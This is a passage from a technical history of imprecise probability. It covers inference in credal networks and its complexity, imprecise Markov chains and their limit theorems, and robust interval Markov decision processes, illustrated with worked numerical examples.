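3. **At A.** The odds of a fault before the report are between 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Multiplying by the ratios gives odds between 0.33 and 2.05, and therefore a probability between 0.25 and 0.67.

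To bound P(B | C), the algorithm also needs the message from A to B, which is the interval from 0.22 to 0.54 for P(B). The endpoints correspond to odds of 0.28 and 1.17. Multiplying these odds by 2 and 4.5 respectively and converting back gives a probability of the alarm between 0.36 and 0.84.

When a variable has several children, the algorithm multiplies the ratios from them, lower ends with lower ends and upper with upper. When a variable has m parents, the algorithm tries all 2ᵐ combinations of the ends of their intervals. In the message to one parent, the other parents' probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, and the algorithm must use the same values in both. The work at each variable is exponential in its number of parents, but Fagiuoli and Zaffalon show that the total is linear in the size of the network if the number of parents is bounded.

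The intervals are exact for two reasons. First, messages that meet at a variable in a polytree come from parts of the graph that share no credal set, so the worst case for one message is compatible with the worst case for another. In a graph with a loop, a single credal set could influence two messages, and the worst case for each could require a different member of it. Second, a credal set for a binary variable is an interval, so two numbers describe it regardless of how many combinations of probabilities it summarizes. A chain of 20 binary variables with an interval for every probability has 39 credal sets and about 550 billion combinations of endpoints, yet 2U needs only a handful of evaluations for each arrow.

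The credal set of a three-state variable is a polygon, and the number of its corners can multiply from one variable to the next. Cozman and de Campos (2004), in *Local Computation in Credal Networks*, describe a polytree of five four-state variables in which every credal set has three extreme points. One message in it may need as many as 3²² extreme points, about 31 billion, so the message can be as complicated as the part of the network it summarises.

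The intelligence graph is not a polytree, because the decision to invade affects the attack and the build-up, and both of these affect the invasion. But if we want the chance of an attack given a rise in propaganda, and nobody has observed the build-up or the invasion, those two variables don't affect the answer. The other six form a polytree of binary variables, so 2U gives exact bounds.

Da Rocha and Cozman reached the same result for binary polytrees with a different algorithm, which also works on other networks. It sums out variables one at a time and keeps a separate set of intermediate functions for each value of the conditioning variables. Before each step, it discards the functions that are not extreme points. Their earlier attempt to do this without separate sets removed almost nothing in spaces of about six or more dimensions. Separate sets have fewer dimensions, so the algorithm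 discards far more functions. On a network for diagnosing why a car will not start, in which they gave two variables a third state, the algorithm examined 3,490 of more than a billion combinations.

### Hardness

Da Rocha and Cozman also offered a proof that inference in general polytrees is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. They started from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to exactly L. In their network, each number has a variable whose credal set contains two distributions, one that puts all its probability on 0 and one that puts it all on the number itself. A chain of other variables adds up the results. The upper probability that the total is L is 1 if some subset adds up to L.

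The proof has a gap. Each variable has one state for every possible total, and the number of totals grows exponentially with the number of digits in the inputs. Large inputs therefore produce a network too big to write down in polynomial time. For small inputs, tabulating the reachable totals solves subset-sum quickly.

De Campos and Cozman (2005), in *The Inferential Complexity of Bayesian and Credal Networks*, settled the matter. Their lecture slides, de Campos and Cozman (2008), *Credal networks*, sketch a proof that starts from the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to true-or-false variables satisfies at least k of m given clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, and an assignment satisfies it if at least one of them holds.

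Give each logical variable X_i an unrestricted probability of being true, anywhere from 0 to 1. Next to these variables runs a chain S_0, S_1, …, S_n, in which S_i has the parents S_{i−1} and X_i. Each S_i has a state for every clause and an extra state 0, and S_0 is uniform over all m + 1 states. If the chain is in the state for a clause and the value of X_i satisfies that clause, the chain moves to 0. Otherwise it stays where it is. After the last variable, the chain is still in a clause's state, with probability 1/(m + 1), only if the assignment fails to satisfy that clause. Hence

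$$P(S_n=0)=\frac{1+\text{number of satisfied clauses}}{m+1}.$$

The upper probability is reached at extreme points, where each X_i is certainly true or certainly false, so it gives the largest number of clauses that an assignment can satisfy. With the clauses "X₁ or X₂", "not X₁" and "not X₂", the upper probability of state 0 is 3/4, because at most two of the three can be true at once. If all three could be true, it would be 1. The graph is a polytree, and the chain has only one more state than there are clauses, so an algorithm that computed upper probabilities on polytrees in polynomial time would also solve the logical problem in polynomial time.

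Computing bounds on polytrees is no harder than NP, because anyone given the right extreme points can check the answer by solving one Bayesian network, which takes polynomial time on a polytree. The number of states in the hardness proof grows with the number of clauses, but later work found that the problem is hard even in trees where one variable has three states and the rest have two.

De Campos and Cozman proved that inference in credal networks with unrestricted graphs is complete for NP with a PP oracle, meaning that it belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it. PP contains questions such as whether most assignments satisfy a formula, and a PP oracle is a hypothetical subroutine that answers them in one step. The reduction starts from a formula with two groups of variables, x and y, and asks whether some choice of x makes the formula true for most choices of y. The network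 gives each x variable an unrestricted probability and each y variable probability 1/2, and it has an additional variable for each logical operation in the formula. The upper probability that the formula is true is then the largest share of y assignments that make it true under any single choice of x. The search over x corresponds to the NP part of the class. Counting the y assignments corresponds to the PP part and is already as hard as inference in a Bayesian network. All the variables in the reduction can be binary, so limiting variables to two states does not lower the worst-case complexity when the graph can have loops.

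### Approximate bounds

An outer approximation contains the exact interval, and an inner approximation lies inside it. Outer approximations are safe for a cautious user but may be too wide to be useful. Inner approximations can make a conclusion look more certain than it is.

Tessem's method follows Pearl's algorithm on a polytree but replaces each set of distributions with an interval for each state, which gives an outer approximation. Suppose the exact message for a variable with three states is the segment between (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the next variable is 1 with probability 0.5, 0.9 or 0.1 in the three states. Every distribution on the segment gives a probability of exactly 0.5. The intervals are 0.2 to 0.6 for the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 for the others. They also allow (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which give 0.42 and 0.58, so the approximate answer is 0.42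 to 0.58.

Cozman and de Campos tightened the method by solving a small optimisation problem to compute each interval. On networks of 37 variables with the layout of Alarm, a standard test network, the average error was 5.6% when the variables had two states and 22.3% when they had three. Each average covers ten random networks, with the most difficult query used in each.

Local search gives an inner approximation. It starts with one extreme point from each credal set, changes one set's choice at a time to the best available, and stops when no single change helps. It always stops, because each change improves the result and there are finitely many combinations, but it may stop before reaching the optimum. Suppose X and Y are independent, each is 1 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, and Z is 1 when X and Y agree. With both probabilities at 0.8, Z is 1 with probability 0.68. Lowering either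 one alone to 0.1 reduces this to 0.26, so the search stops at 0.68. The upper probability is 0.82, reached when both are 0.1.

Cano and colleagues used genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse choice to escape local optima. According to Cozman and de Campos, the simple search still found the exact answer in most of the medium-sized networks they tried.

Branch and bound combines inner and outer approximations. In *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities*, da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos (2003) start from the whole credal network and split its credal sets into ever smaller sets until only Bayesian networks remain. An outer approximation gives an upper bound on the probability for each partly split network, and the search uses these bounds to discard networks, as Satia and Lave's implicit enumeration discards plans. In one test the search reached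 the exact answer after examining 4,634 of 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) possible combinations. Stopping the search early still gives a valid interval for the upper probability, from the best value found to the highest remaining bound.

Another approach is to solve the whole problem with a numerical solver. In a chain of five variables with three states each, the probability that the last variable is in a given state is a sum of 81 products of five probabilities. Cozman and de Campos introduce the probabilities of the second, third and fourth variables as unknowns, which leaves 30 products of two. The result is a multilinear programme, in which unknowns are multiplied by one another but never by themselves. Solvers handle it by branch and bound, using linear programmes to compute upper bounds.

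Another local search method fixes the distributions of every variable but one, solves the linear programme that remains, and moves on to the next variable. It works directly from inequalities like White and Eldeib's, so it doesn't need a list of extreme points, which can be enormous even when there are only a few inequalities.

Mauá and Cozman also describe a later algorithm by Mauá and colleagues that bounds its error in advance. Each combination of extreme points gives a pair of numbers. The first, q, is the probability that the evidence and the queried event both occur, and the second, p, is the probability that the evidence occurs and the queried event does not. The upper probability is the largest q/(p + q), so a pair can be discarded if another has a p no larger and a q no smaller. For the fault and the alarm, q = ab and p = (1 − a)c. The combination a = 0.4, b = 0.9, c = 0.1 has the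 largest q, 0.36, and the smallest p, 0.06, so the other seven can be discarded.

In a larger network the algorithm prunes in this way after summing out each group of variables. If it also drops pairs that are only slightly better than a survivor, the error stays below any chosen ε, and the running time is polynomial in the network's size and 1/ε. This guarantee requires a limit on the number of states and on the treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from a tree. Without a limit on the number of states, no polynomial-time algorithm can give such a guarantee unless P = NP. In practice the approximate version takes about as long as the exact one.

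## 1994 to 2009: Markov chains whose transition probabilities are sets

A Markov chain is a Bayesian network whose variables form a sequence, each the parent of the next. With a credal set of transition probabilities for each state, it becomes a credal network, but people who use Markov chains usually want to predict hundreds of steps ahead or know where the process eventually settles. Mathematicians studied these questions largely separately from AI researchers.

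### Products of matrices

Hartfiel defined a Markov set-chain in *Sequential limits in Markov set-chains* (1991), and he and Seneta developed the theory in 1994. An ordinary chain has one transition matrix, whose rows are the distributions over the next state. A set-chain has a set 𝒯 of such matrices, and the matrix may change at each step. The possible n-step matrices are therefore all the products

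$$\mathcal{T}^{\,n}=\{T_1T_2\cdots T_n:\;T_1,\dots,T_n\in\mathcal{T}\}.$$

Multiplying every possible starting distribution by every matrix in 𝒯ⁿ gives the set of possible distributions after n steps. Hartfiel's book *Markov set-chains* (1998) studies when these sets converge even though the matrix keeps changing.

*Imprecise Markov chains* (Škulj, 2010) illustrates ordinary chains with a television viewer who may change channel whenever a programme ends. Suppose there are two channels, a and b. A viewer of a stays there with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and a viewer of b moves to a with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The set of possible values for each row of the matrix has two extreme points, so 𝒯 has four corner matrices. There are 16 products of corner matrices for two steps and 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, for ten.

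With two states this growth causes few problems, because the set of distributions is always an interval, as in the 2U algorithm. Škulj warns that with three or more states, the number of extreme points of the set and the number of inequalities that describe it may rise rapidly with the number of steps.

The sets may not even be convex unless the rows are separately specified. Suppose a process starts in state 1 with an unknown probability t and otherwise in state 2. From state 1 it stays put with probability u and otherwise moves to state 3. From state 2 it stays put with probability 1 − u and otherwise moves to state 3. Both t and u can be anything from 0 to 1, so the set of starting distributions and the set of transition matrices are convex. After one step the process is certain to be in state 1 if t = u = 1, and certain to be in state 2 if t = u = 0. But no choice of t and u makes states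 1 and 2 equally likely and rules out state 3, so the midpoint of these two distributions is impossible. If the two rows had separate parameters, every mixture would be possible.

### Interval chains

Kozine and Utkin (2002), in *Interval-Valued Finite Markov Chains*, came to the subject from engineering and, according to later authors, did not know Hartfiel's work. They argued that exact probabilities are often unavailable because they are too expensive or technically difficult to obtain, or because the situation is unique, and that expert judgement and generic data cannot supply them without arbitrary assumptions. They represented each probability by an interval and used linear programming for the calculations.

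Škulj allowed bounds on the probability of every set of states, not only of single states. In *Regular finite Markov chains with interval probabilities* (2007), he explains that such bounds generally cannot describe the set of distributions after a step exactly, even if they describe the starting set and the rows of the matrix exactly. He therefore finds the tightest bounds after each step and starts the next step from all the distributions that satisfy them. This set contains the true one, so the method gives an outer approximation. His *Discrete time Markov chains with interval probabilities* (2009) extends the work to arbitrary convex sets.

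Škulj's example has three states, with the following ranges for the transition probabilities.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

His approximation gives a lower bound of 0.244 on the long-run probability of state 3. To see how much too low this bound might be, he generated 100,000 random matrices within the ranges and found each one's invariant distribution, which a step with that matrix leaves unchanged. The lowest probability of state 3 among them was 0.275, so the true lower bound lies between 0.244 and 0.275.

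### The event tree

*Imprecise Markov Chains and Their Limit Behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2009) works with expectations instead of tracking sets of distributions. It begins with an event tree, whose root is the moment before anything has happened. Each node, called a situation, is a history of the states so far, with one branch to each possible next state. Attaching a probability distribution to every branching point gives a probability tree, which can be used to compute the expected value of any payoff, including one that depends on the whole path.

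In an imprecise Markov chain, each situation has a local credal set over the next state. The Markov condition applies to these sets, so two histories that end in the same state have the same credal set. Choosing one distribution from the local credal set in every situation gives a compatible probability tree. The choices may differ after two histories that end in the same state, so a compatible tree need not be a Markov chain. The lower expectation of a payoff is its smallest expected value over all compatible trees.

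There are too many trees to list. Over ten steps from a known channel, the viewer's chain has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations, each with a choice between two extreme points, which gives 2¹⁰²³ trees, about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

### Working backwards

Let f be a payoff that depends on the path, and write Q(x) for the credal set over the next state when the current state is x. The law of iterated lower expectations is

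$$\underline{E}(f\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)=\min_{q\in Q(x_k)}\sum_{y}q(y)\,\underline{E}(f\mid x_1,\dots,x_k,y).$$

The left side is a minimum over all the choices nature makes from situation (x₁, …, x_k) onwards. Once nature has picked q there, the expected payoff is the average of the expected payoffs in the situations that follow, weighted by q(y). The parts of the tree below those situations have no choices in common, so nature can minimise each of them separately. Because the weights are never negative, doing so also minimises the average for any q. Nature then only has to choose q to minimise that average.

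If the payoff h depends only on the state n steps ahead, the histories drop out. The lower transition operator turns a payoff on next states into its lower expectation from each current state:

$$(\underline{T}h)(x)=\min_{q\in Q(x)}\sum_y q(y)\,h(y).$$

Applying the lower transition operator n times to h gives the lower expectation of h after n steps from each starting state. This recursion is the max-min Bellman equation without a planner, intermediate rewards or discounting. If the starting state is also uncertain, the last step is to take the lower expectation of the result over the initial credal set. De Cooman and colleagues mostly write the theory with upper expectations, which follow the same rules with a maximum in place of the minimum.

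For the viewer, let h be 1 on channel a and 0 on channel b. One application of the lower operator gives 0.6 from a and 0.3 from b. These two numbers are the payoff for the second application. Channel a is still the better one, so nature again makes it as unlikely as it can:

- from a, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48;
- from b, 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39.

The upper operator gives 0.8 and 0.5 after one step, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 after two steps.

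| Steps ahead | Probability of channel a, starting from a | Starting from b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.48 to 0.74 | 0.39 to 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.444 to 0.722 | 0.417 to 0.695 |
| Limit | 0.43 to 0.71 | 0.43 to 0.71 |

The difference between the two lower bounds is 0.3 after one step, 0.09 after two and 0.027 after three, and the upper bounds approach each other at the same rate. Nature's worst choice of transition probabilities to channel a is always 0.6 and 0.3, so the lower limit is the invariant probability of a under the matrix with those entries, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 3/7. The upper limit is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 5/7.

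Each step needs one small minimisation per state, so ten steps of the viewer's chain take 20 minimisations instead of a million products. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of steps, as it does with exact probabilities. With interval bounds, each minimisation is as quick as the one for the factory's output and needs no linear programme.

Working backwards requires general payoffs, even when the goal is only to bound the probability of an event. Applying the operator once turns the payoffs 1 and 0 into 0.6 and 0.3, which are not the indicator of any event. Škulj's forward method lost information here because bounds on the probabilities of events do not determine the lower expectations of other payoffs.

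Backward recursion also solves Škulj's three-state example. Start with a payoff of 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. The lower operator gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 from states 1, 2 and 3, and a second application gives 0.19, 0.29 and 0.28. State 3 now has a slightly lower value than state 2, so at all earlier steps the minimizing transition probabilities favour state 3 over state 2. The values from all three states converge to 0.246, close to the 0.244 that Škulj computed.

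De Cooman and colleagues apply the method to systems that fail once any k of their n components have failed. The state is the number of failures so far, and the calculation goes through the components one at a time. If a system has ten components, fails when three of them do, and each component works with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, the system fails with a probability between 0.012 and 0.18. Because an extra failure never helps the system, the upper bound comes from setting every component's probability of working to 0.85 and the lower bound from setting it to 0.95, and each bound is a binomial sum. They note that a component's reliability may depend on its age, the climate or the failure of other components, in which case an expert may be able to give only bounds.

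They also recount a 2007 master's thesis in which Dhaenens tested the matrices biologists use for the probabilities that one amino acid mutates into another. The entries are estimates, and biologists apply the matrices over long evolutionary times, so small errors could have grown with each step. In Dhaenens's simulations, the imprecision did not blow up even after many steps.

### The limit theorem

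For an ordinary chain, the Perron–Frobenius theorem states that if some power of the transition matrix has only positive entries, the distribution over states converges to a single limit, whatever the starting distribution. De Cooman and colleagues prove a counterpart for chains with finitely many states and the same credal sets at every step. Their condition, which they call regularly absorbing, has two parts:

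1. At least one state has a positive upper probability from every state, at every sufficiently large number of steps. The states with this property form the top class.
2. From every state outside the top class, the lower probability of being in the top class after some number of steps is positive.

Under this condition, the lower expectation of every payoff h on the state at time n converges as n grows, and the limit does not depend on the initial credal set. The limiting lower expectation is also the only one that satisfies

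$$\underline{E}_\infty(\underline{T}h)=\underline{E}_\infty(h)\quad\text{for every payoff }h.$$

De Cooman and colleagues published an earlier version of the theorem in 2008 under a stronger assumption, that for some n the upper probability of going from any state to any state in n steps is positive. To see why this is enough, let δ be the smallest of these upper probabilities, let M and m be the largest and smallest values of h, and let y be a state where h equals m. From any starting state, some allowed choice of transition probabilities gives y a probability of at least δ after n steps, and h is at most M in the other states. So the lower expectation of h after n steps is at most M − δ(M − m), and it is never below m. The gap between the lower expectations from the best and worst starting states is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − δ every n steps. The highest value never rises and the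 lowest never falls, so all the values converge to the same number.

For the viewer, n = 1 and δ = 0.4, the upper probability of leaving channel a. The argument therefore guarantees that the gap shrinks to at most 0.6 of its size at each step, and it actually shrinks to 0.3.

The second part of the condition matters when some states are outside the top class. Suppose that viewers never leave channel b, and that a viewer of a moves to b with a probability between 0 and 0.5. The top class is channel b, but nature can keep a viewer on a for ever. At every future time, the upper probability of being on a is therefore 1 for a viewer who starts on a and 0 for one who starts on b. Škulj (2012) analyses chains of this kind in *A classification of invariant distributions and convergence of imprecise Markov chains*. They can have several invariant credal sets, and any mixture of two invariant sets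 is also invariant. He traces the complication to transitions with a positive upper and a zero lower probability, which nature can allow or prevent and which ordinary chains do not have.

Earlier convergence theorems required stronger conditions. Škulj required in 2007 that, for some n, every product of n matrices from the set have only positive entries. Hartfiel required that, for some n, any two rows of any such product give positive probability to some common state. De Cooman and colleagues prove that Hartfiel's condition implies theirs, and they show that the converse fails with an example in which every transition can have any probability from 0 to 1. From every state, the lower expectation of a payoff is then its worst value after one step and at every later step, so the bounds converge. But the set contains the matrix that leaves every state where it is, and a process that follows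 this matrix always stays in its starting state. So the bounds can converge even when some processes within them keep depending on where they started, whereas Hartfiel's condition ensures that the influence of the starting state disappears over time in every process.

A limit can also be uninformative. De Cooman and colleagues take an exact chain and suppose that at each step, with probability ε, nature chooses the next state freely. If the exact chain picks one of two states at random at each step and ε is 0.1, the long-run probability of either state is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the exact chain alternates strictly between the two states, the range is 0 to 1 for any positive ε. Alternation preserves the effect of each free choice, so nature can always pick the state that leads to a given outcome at a given time, and over a long run it almost certainly gets at least one such choice.

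*Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* reports a later theorem by Škulj and Hable that gives a necessary and sufficient condition. The bounds converge to a limit independent of the starting state if and only if the weak coefficient of ergodicity is below 1 for some number of steps n. The coefficient for n steps is the largest difference between the upper expectations from two starting states, over all pairs of states and all payoffs between 0 and 1. For one step of the viewer's chain, it is 0.3, while Hartfiel's coefficient, the largest difference between the rows of a single matrix in the set, is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

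### Three readings of the same sets

The ranges for the viewer's choices do not settle what nature may do with them. As with the two tosses of a coin, there are three possible readings:

- **Fixed matrix.** One transition matrix within the ranges applies at every step, but nobody knows which. Škulj attributes this reading to Kozine and Utkin.
- **Changing matrix.** A different matrix may apply at each step, but it is the same for every history. Hartfiel's set-chains and Škulj's interval chains work this way.
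- **Choice by history.** Nature may choose a new distribution in every situation of the event tree, as de Cooman and colleagues allow.

A viewer of channel a stays for the next programme with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. If this probability is a fixed number p, the probability of staying once and then leaving is p(1 − p), which is between 0.16 and 0.24. If the matrix may change between programmes, the probability of staying once and then leaving can be as low as 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 or as high as 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

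Letting the transition probabilities depend on the history does not raise the highest probability here, because only one history leads to the event. For any single path, the highest probability is the product of the upper probabilities of its steps. The history matters when the payoff compares states at different times. Suppose someone watching channel a will watch three more programmes, and we want the highest probability that the first and third are on the same channel.

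| Reading | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| Fixed matrix | 0.670 |
| Changing matrix | 0.674 |
| Choice by history | 0.714 |

The highest probability of keeping the viewer on a for the first programme is 0.8, and this is nature's best choice. From there, the highest probability that the third programme is on a is 0.74. If the viewer moves to b instead, nature's best choices are those that make b most likely for the third programme. If those choices can depend on the history, this probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61. If nature can only pick one matrix for each step, it must use the same matrices whether the viewer started on a or b. The matrix that favours a at the last step is better overall, but it gives a probability of only 0.41 for viewers who went to b. The total is therefore 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.714 when the choices can depend on the history, and 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 ×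 0.41 = 0.674 when they can't.

De Cooman and colleagues prove that a changing matrix and a choice by history give the same bounds for a payoff that depends on the state at a single time, so the set-chains and the lower transition operator agree for such payoffs. They also connect the two readings to credal networks, where strong independence corresponds to the changing matrix and epistemic irrelevance to the choice by history.

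Keeping the matrix fixed can narrow the bounds even on probabilities at a single time. In Škulj's three-state example, no fixed matrix has a long-run probability of state 3 below 0.25, but the lower limit is 0.246 if the matrix can change. Getting below 0.25 requires transitions that avoid state 3 on the last steps but favor it over state 2 earlier, and a fixed matrix cannot do both.

A fixed matrix is a special case of a sequence of matrices that may change over time, which is itself a special case of a choice of matrix that may depend on the history. The bounds from backward recursion are therefore valid under all three readings, but they may be wider than necessary if we assume a fixed matrix. Computing the exact bounds under that assumption is harder. The same unknown probabilities apply at every step, so we cannot minimise over the parts of the tree separately, and the method of extreme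 points may fail, as it did for the fixed coin.

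## 2000 to 2013: when worst-case planning can be done step by step

White and Eldeib's linear programmes are slow to solve when there are many states, and neither White and Eldeib nor Satia and Lave had stated the conditions under which the max-min Bellman equation gives the true worst case. Work from the late 1990s onwards dealt with both problems.

### Merging states into intervals

A state described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible values, too many to list. Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, shrink such problems by grouping states. Two states may share a group if their rewards differ by at most ε and, for every action, so do their probabilities of moving to each group. The algorithm starts with groups of states that have similar rewards, then splits any group whose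 members differ by more than ε until no group needs splitting. With ε = 0 it finds the smallest exact model. A larger ε never produces more groups than this and often produces far fewer. However, deciding whether a grouping of a given size exists is NP-complete, so the splits are heuristic.

Each group of merged states becomes one state of a smaller process whose transition probabilities are intervals. If one of two merged states moves to a target with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.5, the merged state gets the interval [0.2, 0.5]. Dean and colleagues call the result a bounded-parameter Markov decision process. In the example below, the targets C, D and E currently have values 10, 4 and 0.

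| | C | D | E | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Second state | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| Merged state, worst case | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Merged state, best case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

The worst case comes from the rule that gave the lower expectation of the factory's output, which assigns the spare probability to the worst targets first. The planner sorts the targets by their current values only once per round, because the same order works for every state and action. Merging the two states widens the range from 4.4–5.8 to 4.0–6.2, because the intervals allow distributions that neither state has.

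The lower values of the merged process are still lower bounds for the original process. Suppose that from tomorrow on, every state's value is at least its group's lower value. Each state's real transition probabilities lie within its group's intervals, so its value today is also at least the group's lower value. But the process may be in different states of a group on different visits, so nature must be free to choose new transition probabilities on every visit.

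Givan, Leach and Dean prove in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000) that the method converges in a polynomial number of rounds for a fixed discount factor. The 1997 experiments were on self-described "toy" problems, but the model is still in use under the name interval MDP, for example in the software package *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024). The algorithm in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) computes a lower and an upper value for each state together, with nature choosing the worst transitions for each, so the answer lies between the two values.

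### Rectangularity

In Iyengar's formulation, a set of transition models is rectangular if it is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}M(s,a).$$

The choice of a distribution in one place then doesn't restrict the choice in another place or at a later time. Iyengar took the term from the economists Epstein and Schneider, whose 2003 paper uses the assumption to keep plans consistent as information arrives.

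Iyengar proves the max-min Bellman equation for a finite number of steps in three parts. First, nature can minimise one step at a time, as in the law of iterated lower expectations. Second, the planner can likewise work out the best continuation for each situation and combine these into one policy. Third, tossing a coin between actions does not help. Nature chooses from a separate set of transition probabilities for each action, so a mixture's worst case is the weighted average of the actions' worst cases, which cannot exceed the best of them.

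The planner therefore loses nothing by using a deterministic rule that depends only on the current state and the time. With discounting and an infinite horizon, the rule doesn't need to depend on the time either. If there are also finitely many states and actions, some rule that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal.

### Credal sets from data

Iyengar also takes up the question of where the sets come from, and credits the main results to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who had worked on aircraft routing. Suppose that the owner of the machine ran it on 100 days and it was still good the next day after 85 of them. The estimated distribution q gives good a probability of 0.85 and broken 0.15. Relative entropy measures how far another distribution p is from q:

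$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{q(s')}.$$

The credal set contains every p with D(p‖q) at most t. For a 95% confidence set with k states and n observations, t is approximately the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. Here t = 3.84/200 = 0.0192, so the probability that the machine stays good is between 0.776 and 0.915.

In the worst case, running the machine every day is now worth 3.32, compared with 4.14 for servicing it. The owner would switch to running only when the lower end of the interval passed 0.843. If the machine went on surviving 85% of its days, that would take about 9,000 days of running, because running is only slightly better than servicing at that survival rate. In return, the owner gets a guarantee. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the max-min policy earns at least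 its worst-case value with a probability at least as high as the probability that the sets contain the true transition probabilities.

With many states, finding the worst distribution in an entropy set looks like a large problem, but its dual has a single unknown λ:

$$\min_{D(p\|q)\le t}E_p[v]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[-\lambda t-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}q(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda}\Big].$$

A bisection search solves it, with one pass over the states at each step. Iyengar also gives two approximations that need only a sort and a pass. One replaces the entropy with the sum of (p − q)²/q, which is never smaller than the entropy and so produces a smaller set. Iyengar calls it conservative, but a smaller set protects against less. For the machine, the set starts at 0.80 instead of 0.776. The other approximation limits the sum of absolute differences and produces a larger set, which starts at about 0.75.

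In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and ten actions, robust value iteration took about as many rounds as ordinary value iteration but nearly twice as long (8.8 seconds against 4.7). With 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds against 136. In another test, on randomly generated problems of when to stop a process, the robust policy based on 95% confidence sets earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy if the estimates were exactly right, and more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar describes these results as preliminary.

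### What the assumption costs

Suppose a process moves to one of two states with probability one half each. It succeeds with probability t in the first state and 1 − t in the second, where t is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The chance of success is ½t + ½(1 − t), which is 0.5 whatever t is. A rectangular set drops the link between the two states, so t can be 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second, and the lower probability of success falls to 0.3. A planner offered a sure payment of 0.4 in either state, in place of a payoff of 1 for success, would accept it in both, although refusing it in both has an expected payoff of 0.5 for every t.

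Iyengar illustrates the same problem with an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest blue or green. Someone draws a ball and reveals first whether it is green, then its color. Suppose 15 to 45 of the balls are blue. The chance that the ball is not green is then between 1/2 and 5/6, and if it is not green, the chance that it is red is between 0.4 and 2/3. In any single urn, the probability of red is 1/3, because extra blue balls make "not green" more likely but make red less likely once green is ruled out. A rectangular set allows one urn for the first report and another for the second. The probability of red then ranges from 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2 to 5/6 × 2/3 ≈ 0.56, so assuming rectangularity makes a known probability uncertain.

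Nature's choices can also be linked across time, if nature chooses a state's transition probabilities once and not each time the process returns to that state. To decide whether this assumption fits, Iyengar compares how quickly the process returns to a state with how quickly the probabilities there change. A driver may return to a junction after traffic conditions have changed, so nature can choose again, but a data packet returns to a node before network conditions have changed, so a single choice fits better.

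As with Satia and Lave's equation, the difference matters only for policies that can change their actions over time, and Iyengar concludes that the best policy against a fixed nature is one that learns. But if every state-action pair has its own set, learning cannot raise the max-min value. Dean and colleagues' pessimistic model shows why, because it gives each state and action the distribution that is worst for the max-min values V. This model is a single process with fixed probabilities, and V solves its ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy, even one that uses the full history, earns more than V in it. A learning policy may do better if the true process is more favourable than this one, but the maximin rule counts only the worst case.

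### Sets linked across actions

A weaker assumption keeps the states separate but lets a state's credal set link its actions. Each member of the set M(s) is then a whole table with one distribution for every action, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in M(s)}\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)V(s')\Big],$$

where π is a probability distribution over actions. Grand-Clément calls such sets s-rectangular, and sets that are separate for each state and action sa-rectangular.

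Suppose that t and 1 − t in the earlier example are the success probabilities of two actions in one state. Each action alone has a lower success probability of 0.3. A planner who tosses a fair coin to choose between them succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever t is, so the best worst-case policy is now randomized. The coin helps because nature can choose t based on the planner's odds, but must do so before the coin lands. With separate sets for the two actions, nature could use t = 0.3 for one and t = 0.7 for the other, and the planner would succeed with probability 0.3 even with the coin.

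Grand-Clément proves that if the sets of transition probabilities are closed, convex and s-rectangular, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, though it may have to randomise. In an example with two states, two actions, rewards of 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 1/2, the optimal policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. Because this number is irrational, it cannot be the only solution of a linear programme with whole-number inputs.

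Convexity is essential here, as another of Grand-Clément's examples shows. A room has two buttons. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. Either way, the planner then returns to the room. The discount factor is 0.9.

| What the planner knows | Best worst-case total |
|---|---|
| The same button always pays, and the other never does | 4.29 |
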